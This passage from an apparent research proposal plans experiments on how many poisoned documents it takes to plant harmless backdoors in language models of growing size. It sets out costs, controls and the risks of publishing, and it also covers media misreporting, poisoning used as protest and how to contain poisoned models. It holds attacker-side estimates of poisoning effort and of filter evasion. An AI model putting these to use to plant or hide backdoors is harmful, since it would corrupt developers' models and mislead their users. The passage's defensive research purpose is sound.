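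Backdoors are more alike than those ten experiments were, and Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours. A model that has learned 50 triggers might learn a general rule that an odd continuation follows a rare string, and then need fewer documents to learn the next trigger. The measured threshold would then be lower than the number of documents an attacker needs to plant a single backdoor. This rule could take a long time to form, so a brief test might not detect it.

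Wei and colleagues used a slower but more direct check. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of the three categories of inserted text, and compared them with the model that had all three. Each category gave about the same results alone as in combination. This shows that whole categories didn't interfere with each other at that size, though one text could still have affected another.

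For backdoors, the check has to cover several model sizes, because the 64 million tokens would make up 0.5% of a 12-billion-token training set but only 0.005% of one with 1.4 trillion. If the backdoors reinforce each other, the effect will probably be strongest in the smallest models, and that alone would make the threshold seem to rise with scale. Three interference runs at each of 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, plus one clean model per size, would cost about $49,000. Nearly all of that is for the 7-billion-parameter models, since a run at 600 million parameters costs only about $80.

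### What a shared run gives up

All the backdoors in a run share one seed, one data order and one model. A bad stretch of training that weakens one backdoor may weaken them all, so 12 triggers in one model provide less evidence than 12 separate models.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much less. Let ρ be the share of the variation in results that comes from things all the triggers in a run have in common. Then n triggers carry as much information as

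n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 12 triggers are worth 3.8 independent tests and 108 are worth 4.8. However many triggers the researchers add, they can never get beyond 1/ρ, or 5. If ρ is 0.02, the 12 triggers are worth nearly 10.

Nobody has published a value of ρ for backdoors. Researchers can estimate it from small models, which they can afford to train with several seeds. Because ρ may be different in a larger model, the uncertainty on a single 70-billion-parameter result should be wider than an estimate based only on the spread among its triggers.

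A shared run also can't show how much any one backdoor harms general performance, since the model contains all of them. And it uses only one learning rate, which matters because a lower rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning.

### A programme in stages

The costs below assume $2.74 per chip-hour and no allowance for failures.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
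| Grid of small models, 33 runs | 89,000 | $240,000 |
| Interference and clean runs | 18,000 | $49,000 |
| Check on resumed training, up to 32 billion parameters | 27,000 | $73,000 |
| 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, with post-training | 490,000 | $1.3 million |
| Extension of that run to 4.2 trillion tokens | 900,000 | $2.5 million |
| 400 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens | 13 million | $37 million |

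The first four stages would cost about $1.7 million, or $2.2 million with the 30% allowance. A team that stopped before the 70-billion-parameter run would spend about $360,000 and still have much better evidence than exists now.

Researchers would train models of three sizes, each on up to four amounts of text, so that size and data vary independently. The table gives the tokens per parameter for each combination.

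| Parameters | 12 billion tokens | 40 billion | 140 billion | 560 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 20 | 67 | 233 | 933 |
| 2 billion | 6 | 20 | 70 | 280 |
| 7 billion | not run | 5.7 | 20 | 80 |

The three combinations at 20 tokens per parameter repeat the main 2025 runs. The others cover the high ratios that developers now use. Each combination would have three seeds, each with its own data order and assignment of triggers to poison counts. The three longest runs account for about three quarters of the cost, so a team with less money could train those with one seed.

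At regular checkpoints, the researchers would compare the probability the model assigns to each harmless output with and without its trigger, which gives a continuous measure instead of a pass or fail. The controls are the 12 triggers that never appear in training, strings that resemble the real triggers, and the clean models. A few extra runs at the learning rate planned for the 70-billion-parameter model would show whether the learning rate alone shifts the threshold. At 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, each run would cost about $900.

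If the threshold is 160 documents at 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the hypotheses predict different results at other model sizes and token counts. As before, the exponents are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | In the grid | 70 billion on 1.4 trillion | 70 billion on 4.2 trillion | 400 billion on 8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither size nor data matters | Same threshold everywhere | 160 | 160 | 160 |
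| Faster learning cancels dilution (both exponents 0.3) | Triples from least to most data at 600 million parameters, and halves from smallest to largest model on the same data | 160 | 220 | 160 |
| Slow growth with data (D^0.1) | Rises by half from least to most data | 200 | 220 | 240 |
| Growth in proportion to data | Rises 47-fold from least to most data | 1,600 | 4,800 | 9,100 |
| Larger models need less (P^−0.1) | Falls by a fifth from smallest to largest model | 130 | 130 | 110 |

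The grid separates some of these possibilities better than the large run does. Slow growth and cancellation predict almost the same threshold for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, but in the grid one predicts that the threshold will rise by 50% and the other that it will triple. The table includes proportional growth because it could begin above the model sizes tested in 2025.

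The comparison of resumed and full runs described earlier can reuse the grid's standard models, resuming each from four checkpoints for another 5% of the run. These resumed runs need fewer triggers, because the full set would make up over 10% of the text in the smallest run. The controls resume on clean text only, to show how the models would have changed without the poisoned documents.

If the ratio between the resumed and full thresholds is about the same across sizes, the team could apply the method to OLMo 2 32B, which has about 190 training tokens per parameter. Three resumed runs of 60 billion tokens would cost about $66,000. After correction for the method, a threshold near the grid's value would support the first hypothesis, and one about twice as high would support cancellation. A rise of more than tenfold would suggest that proportional growth has begun. If the ratio changes with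 size, the team should skip the 32-billion-parameter test.

Before the large run begins, and without using any chip time, the researchers would register one predicted range for the threshold after pretraining and another for the threshold after post-training. They need both because existing studies disagree about whether larger models keep more or less of what they learn from poisoned documents. With a grid threshold of 160 documents and no sign of a trend, the first range might be 120 to 210. A result of 400 would count against both a constant threshold and slow growth, while a result of 200 would be consistent with either.

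### The 70-billion-parameter run

Simply repeating the 2025 recipe at a larger size would leave out much of how commercial models are trained. Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller collection of higher-quality text while lowering the learning rate. An attacker's web pages are less likely to be in that collection, so this last stage may contain no poison.

The run should train the model on ordinary web text for the first 90% of training, with the poisoned documents spread evenly through it. For the last 10%, the model would train on curated text with no poisoned documents while the learning rate falls to zero, as it did over the last tenth of Bordt and Pawelczyk's run. A second branch would start at the 90% mark and follow the same schedule, but train on ordinary web text without poisoned documents. If the backdoors are weaker in the main branch than in the second, the curated text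 is the likely cause. If they fade equally in both, the cause is more likely to be time without exposure or the change in learning rate. The second branch would add about $110,000 to the cost.

A high ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to test, because training on 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20 triples the cost. The team could leave the option open by planting a second set of triggers, with the same numbers of poisoned documents spread over three times as much text. If the money runs out at 1.4 trillion tokens, the model will have seen about a third of those documents, which still provide useful data at lower counts. If the run continues to 4.2 trillion, the second set measures the threshold at the higher ratio, and the first set would show how much of a backdoor survives 2.5 trillion tokens or more without another exposure.

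Some triggers should also appear in clean documents at a fixed rate, followed by normal text. At once per 5 billion tokens, such a trigger appears about twice in the smallest grid run and 280 times in the large run of 1.4 trillion tokens. If backdoors with these triggers need more poisoned documents in the large run but other backdoors don't, the likely cause is that the clean text contradicts the poisoned documents.

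After pretraining, the model would go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with a measurement after each stage. Hu and colleagues adapted the published Olmo 3 recipe for these stages, which gives a team without its own methods a starting point. They also used two helpful controls, giving poisoned models the same requests with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger, and giving clean models the requests with the trigger. Here the never-planted triggers can replace the clean model as a control, which saves a second $1.1 million run.

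The set should include at least one harmless action that an agent takes on a computer, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor was hard to detect until after fine-tuning. Its threshold could be as high as about 500,000 documents, so a test that stops at 3,200 may find no effect, which would give only a lower bound. The post-training assumed here costs 10% as much as pretraining, which is modest by the standards of frontier developers, so a backdoor that survives it might not survive more extensive post-training.

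The last comparison is between the thresholds before and after post-training. If both match the grid, the evidence favours a threshold that depends little on scale. If only the threshold after post-training rises, post-training is removing more of the poison's effect from larger models, and clean data isn't diluting the poison during pretraining. If only the threshold before post-training rises, that would suggest backdoors are harder to detect in large models before they learn to follow instructions, which would make tests on pretrained models unreliable.

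### When to pay for a frontier-scale run

A dedicated run with 400 billion parameters would cost about 20 times as much as everything up to and including the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers should decide in advance what would justify it. One reasonable rule starts from a number that matters to defenders, such as 1,000 documents, which one determined person could write. The team would extrapolate the threshold to 18 trillion tokens with every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one, and stop if:

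- the 70-billion-parameter result fell within the registered range;
- the resumed and full runs agree after correction;
- all the extrapolated thresholds, before and after post-training, lie on the same side of 1,000.

If any of these fails, the larger run could change a decision and may be worth its price.

With good measurements, the third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If the threshold stays within the same 25% bracket from 12 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, then by the earlier extrapolation formula, a power law could raise it by at most another 13% at 18 trillion. The remaining risk is that the trend changes somewhere above 1.4 trillion tokens.

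The frontier run would repeat the measurements and controls of the 70-billion-parameter run, but extend the poisoned-document counts to at least 10,000 so that it could detect proportional growth. A threshold of about 160 documents would favour a constant count, while a threshold of several thousand would mean that the small-model results don't hold at this scale. Since most frontier models are mixtures of experts, the matched comparison with dense models should come first. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether an unexpected result came from the model's size or its architecture.

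### Who could run it

A frontier laboratory already planning a run on 8 trillion tokens could do the most expensive stage almost for free. Adding 64 million tokens of harmless backdoors would displace 0.0008% of the text, and processing them would cost about $290. The laboratory would also test its real data, architecture and post-training instead of an imitation. The rule about frontier-scale spending therefore matters less, because a dedicated run is only necessary if no developer will cooperate.

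A laboratory might have good reasons to refuse. The model would probably serve customers, so the laboratory would have to consider how to contain the backdoor. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers mainly fear harm to the training run, but their results suggest that this fear is exaggerated, at least up to 2.7 billion parameters. The laboratory would also get results from only one seed, and it might not want to reveal the model's size or the amount of training data, without which a threshold is hard to interpret. It could instead publish the ratio of the large model's threshold to that of a smaller model trained the same way, along with the approximate ratios of their parameters and training data.

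A government institute is better placed to run the grid and the 70-billion-parameter model. The UK AI Security Institute set a precedent by taking part in the 2025 study. An institute has no product to protect, so it could publish an unwelcome result more easily. It would still need a large cluster for several weeks, and its post-training would probably be simpler than a commercial developer's.

Open-model projects have shown that experiments can fit inside a real training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk name Apertus as an example but note that few open projects have followed it. They have published software for adding experiments to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models by resuming training, which would suit the second stage. Because the training data is public, outsiders could confirm that the triggers don't occur in it by accident. Open developers also tend to train for performance, so their runs would supply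 the high token-to-parameter ratios that are almost too expensive for a dedicated experiment. Apertus 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, close to the ratios of two combinations in the grid.

The cheapest credible arrangement is for an institute or university group to train the small models and register the forecast, and for a developer, open or commercial, to add the backdoors to a large run it was going to pay for anyway. The institute should choose the triggers, assign the poison counts and withhold the assignments from whoever measures the results until the measurements are final. The developer then couldn't tell which results were inconvenient, and neither side could adjust the cut-off to suit the forecast.

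## The risks of running and publishing these experiments

Adding harmless backdoors to a large training run would leave the developer with a model that responds to dozens of hidden triggers. The experiment would also estimate how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Souly and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in 2025. They acknowledged that their findings might make attackers more likely to try poisoning, but judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk. Some of their reasons are sound, but others would not apply to a frontier-scale experiment.

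### The arguments for publishing

Souly and colleagues argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender, who can then inspect the training data and the finished model, has to respond. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

A developer can search a crawler's copy of a page for months after the attacker can no longer change it. But the developer doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a training set of 18 trillion tokens contains 18 billion of them, and a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 18 million. The developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the data, but nobody could read them all to find 250 poisoned ones.

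Attackers can prepare too, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on the poisoned text before posting it. Hu and colleagues add that a filter has little to detect in poison written as ordinary prose, and that it must catch nearly all of the poisoned documents if the attack needs only a few. A developer who discovers the poison only after training may have to train the model again. Defenders therefore have an advantage mainly before training starts, and a larger one if their filters are private.

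Anthropic also argues that the exact count matters little to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting text they control into a training set at all. Graf and colleagues have since estimated that an attempt to place a comment on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of producing a poisoned document in the filtered training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

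Their estimate could be too high or too low for a frontier developer. They used simulations and sandboxes instead of live websites, where bot protection would block some comments, and they tested only one openly published set of filters. An attacker who chose websites carefully might do better than the average. The comments were also short, at 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens), compared with 1,680 tokens for the average poisoned document in the 2025 study. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match 250 of those documents, which would take about 6.5 million attempts.

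For this kind of attacker, the amount of work is

pages to try = threshold count ÷ chance of inclusion.

Needing 250 documents instead of 17,600 therefore saves an attacker as much work as a seventyfold increase in the chance of inclusion. Access is an obstacle, but the count still matters. Anthropic's argument works better for an attacker who already controls a source that developers reliably include. Its example is someone who can guarantee the inclusion of one page and simply makes that page longer. Even that might not work, because the resumed Pythia runs suggested that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, and one long page may supply fewer updates than 250 short ones.

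The last argument is that defenders should be able to learn about a feasible attack before someone carries it out. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says it released the research to raise awareness and prompt developers to protect their models. The study did lead to more research. Graf and colleagues used the 250-document figure to work out how many pages an attacker would need, and propose that developers filter comments separately from a page's main text. Hu and colleagues, who tested a more dangerous backdoor, recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. It is harder to tell whether developers have changed anything, because they rarely describe their filters.

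Souly and colleagues also pointed out that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, since they had not shown that the backdoor survives realistic post-training. A larger study might not be able to offer that reassurance. The proposed 70-billion-parameter run would test whether its backdoors survive such training. If they did, the researchers would have to rely more on choosing harmless behaviours and on keeping the sensitive material private.

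### What a frontier-scale count would add

Publishing how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a frontier model would give attackers information they can't easily get themselves. Training even one 70-billion-parameter model costs over $1 million, and someone who poisons the web instead has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it.

Knowing how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires is most useful to an attacker with limited access, who has to decide whether an attempt is worth making. An attacker who can easily place documents could use ten times as many as the 2025 study suggests and wouldn't need to know the threshold.

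Defenders would learn how strict their filters have to be. Suppose an attacker gets 20,000 poisoned documents past the ordinary filters, and the developer adds another filter to bring the number below the threshold. The table compares three possible thresholds, using Graf and colleagues' estimate for the attacker's side.

| Threshold count | Pages the attacker has to try | Share of the 20,000 documents the extra filter must remove |
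|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 770,000 | 95% |
| 17,600 | 14 million | 12% |

A crude filter might remove 12% of the poison, but removing 99% would be a serious research problem. Developers therefore have good reason to want at least a rough figure for the threshold. Learning that it is high would also help them, provided they don't assume it is high for other behaviours or for fine-tuning.

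A rough estimate of how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires is also useful to attackers, but they still need documents that pass the data filters and teach a harmful behaviour that survives post-training. A study of harmless backdoors doesn't have to supply those. This favours publishing the estimate and withholding the documents.

Before they know the trend, the researchers should commit to publishing it. If a team registers a forecast, trains the model and then says nothing, outsiders will reasonably suspect that the attack worked. If teams publish only reassuring results, outsiders can likewise infer from silence that the results were bad.

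### What earlier teams released

Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data because either might help attackers. But their paper describes how they made the poisoned documents, and Anthropic's summary gives the trigger. Withholding the code and data probably did little to stop a capable attacker, and it made the study harder to repeat.

Hu and colleagues published a link to their code and printed sample poisoned documents in their paper, which makes their work easier for other researchers to check. But their backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command, which is far more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish. Releasing the more harmful attack more openly is hard to justify as a general policy.

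Graf and colleagues released the code for their estimate. They decided against posting comments on real websites because it could have harmed users or systems.

It would be better to publish the training and measurement code but withhold the poisoned documents and the programs that write them. The code would give an attacker little help, since similar tools are already public and a large training run is expensive. It is also what other researchers need most, because small differences in the learning rate or the success criterion can change the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

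### How the public understood the 2025 result

Journalists soon reported the result without its upper limit of 13 billion parameters. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, wrote that the same number of files had affected small models and "the largest models on the market". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* applied the result to "today's most advanced LLMs".

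The researchers were partly responsible for headlines claiming that model size doesn't matter. Anthropic wrote near the start of its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models, but it presented the main result under the words "Model size does not matter for poisoning success". Two of the co-authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, introduced Souly and colleagues' work with the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume". They gave the tested sizes in the next sentence, but headlines tend to come from the first. PC Gamer used "regardless of model size" in its headline about the "250 malicious documents" and quoted the full phrase from Anthropic.

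Some outlets were more careful. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gave the range of sizes, and Malwarebytes noted that the models behind consumer chatbots are much larger than 13 billion parameters. But on 4 December 2026, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) still gave the 250-document figure without a size limit. Similarly, a Chinese news article about Hu and colleagues' study, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), listed the three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, but reported as a general finding that larger models are easier to poison.

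In 2026, people opposed to AI also took up data poisoning as a form of protest. In *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (Stuff, 2026), three academics at Monash University argue that data poisoning can sometimes be justified as civil disobedience. They write that 250 documents could compromise "AI models of any size". They concede that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist, because people trust AI systems too much.

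A web page promoting Poison Fountain, which offers website owners corrupted data to feed to AI companies' crawlers, says Anthropic's October 2025 paper inspired the project. It isn't clear who wrote the page, and Futurism's account of the project's January 2026 launch doesn't mention the paper. The claim shows that someone promoting the project found the paper's result useful, but it is weak evidence about why the organisers began.

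The page also wrongly presents the finding as evidence that a few hundred documents can significantly reduce a model's quality, although the 2025 backdoor had no visible effect without its trigger. According to Futurism, the project supplies computer code containing errors, which is meant to make models worse in general. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor does not indicate how much faulty code that would take.

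AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the Reddit community r/poisonai, which started in January, had 46,000 followers. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its content is clearly satire. The article doesn't mention the 250-document result, and there is no good evidence that the study led to the community or influenced its methods.

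Its best-known success almost certainly came from a search tool finding its posts on the web when users asked, not from poisoned training data. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results repeated the community's joke that President Trump had died of rabies (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). The posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and Dellinger's article appeared on 25 June, which is too soon for a developer to have collected the posts, pretrained a model on them and released it.

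The size of the community supports part of Anthropic's argument about access. A group of 46,000 people could write 17,600 documents without much trouble, so they could write enough even if the number needed grew in proportion to the training data. Agreeing on one trigger and getting the documents into a training set would be much harder.

A team that publishes a larger experiment should put the largest model tested and the type of backdoor in the title, or at least in the first sentence of every summary. This would remove the easiest source of exaggerated headlines, though it wouldn't stop them all.

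### Containing the poisoned model and its data

The simplest protection is to plant behaviours that would do little damage if a stranger discovered the triggers. Gibberish doesn't fully meet this standard because, as Anthropic notes, someone could put its trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve the page. A sudden change of language could also break software that expects answers in English. The gibberish backdoor is still useful for comparison with the 2025 models, so researchers could plant it in a research model that never serves the public. In a production model, small changes of style or wording would be safer.

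Colleagues who reuse the research model may pose a greater risk than people who steal it. Because the model was so expensive to train, someone will eventually want to fine-tune it for another project or use it to write training data. That training data could spread a backdoor even if nobody copies the weights. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a tendency to answer in German passed from one copy of a model to another through lists of numbers. The team should keep the weights on isolated machines, record every copy, label the files as poisoned and delete the checkpoints it no longer needs. It should also ban using the model's output as training data.

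Open-model developers usually want to release their weights. The Hubble and Apertus projects planted harmless texts in the training data of openly available models, so there is a precedent for releasing such models with full disclosure. An open model should contain only the mildest planted behaviours, and its developers should disclose them in the documentation.

Researchers should insert the poisoned documents directly into the training data and never post them on the web, where another developer's crawler could collect them. The program that feeds text to the model can add them as it loads each batch, which avoids creating a poisoned copy of the whole dataset that someone could upload by mistake. A canary string, a unique marker included in each document, would help other developers find and remove leaked files, but researchers should strip it out before training. If every poisoned document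 contained the same canary, the model might learn to respond to the canary instead of the trigger.

Keeping triggers secret also protects the measurement. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 experiment prints the trigger next to ordinary explanatory text, and later web crawls may include that page and others that quote it. If clean text containing a trigger weakens the backdoor, reusing the trigger with newer training data could raise the measured threshold for that reason alone. Each new study needs new triggers, and the team should keep them private at least until it has finished measuring.

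A production model raises further problems, because customers will use it while the backdoors are still there. Customers are very unlikely to activate a secret trigger by accident, but employees can leak triggers and models sometimes reproduce their training data. The developer should measure the backdoors after post-training and then try to remove them before release. Removing them is much easier than removing an attacker's backdoor, because the developer knows every trigger and can fine-tune the model on examples where a normal answer follows it. When Souly and colleagues used such examples, attack success fell close to zero.

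Removal may not be permanent, since later fine-tuning can sometimes bring back behaviour that seems to have gone. The developer should fine-tune a copy of the cleaned model on typical customer data and test every trigger again. If some backdoors return, it can release the model only if the remaining behaviours are mild enough to tolerate. Keeping the backdoors out of the production model altogether would be safer. The developer could copy the model partway through pretraining, poison only the copy and never deploy it. But the developer would have to pay for the extra training, and this would be a resumed run, whose poisoning threshold may not match that of a full run.

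### Telling developers first

Other developers should receive the results before the public does. They can't quickly remove unknown poison from a finished model, but they can change how they filter the data for their next one. A few months' notice would be reasonable, with a fixed publication date so that no developer can delay the study indefinitely.

The notice should also go to developers of open models. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study the data sources and filters these developers publish. They also think models for less widely spoken languages may be easier targets, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is available. The private version of the results could include which kinds of filter caught the poisoned documents and which missed them, since publishing this would help attackers.

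The public paper would give the thresholds with their uncertainty, the model and dataset sizes, the learning rates and the definition of success. It would leave out the documents, triggers and weights. Before training, the team could publish a cryptographic hash of the documents and triggers, which is a short code that changes if the files change but doesn't reveal their contents. An outside auditor with access to the originals could then check that nobody had altered them. Other teams could repeat the experiment with their own poisoned documents. That would be a stronger test than reusing the first team's files, since a threshold that holds for only one set of documents would be a poor basis for defences.
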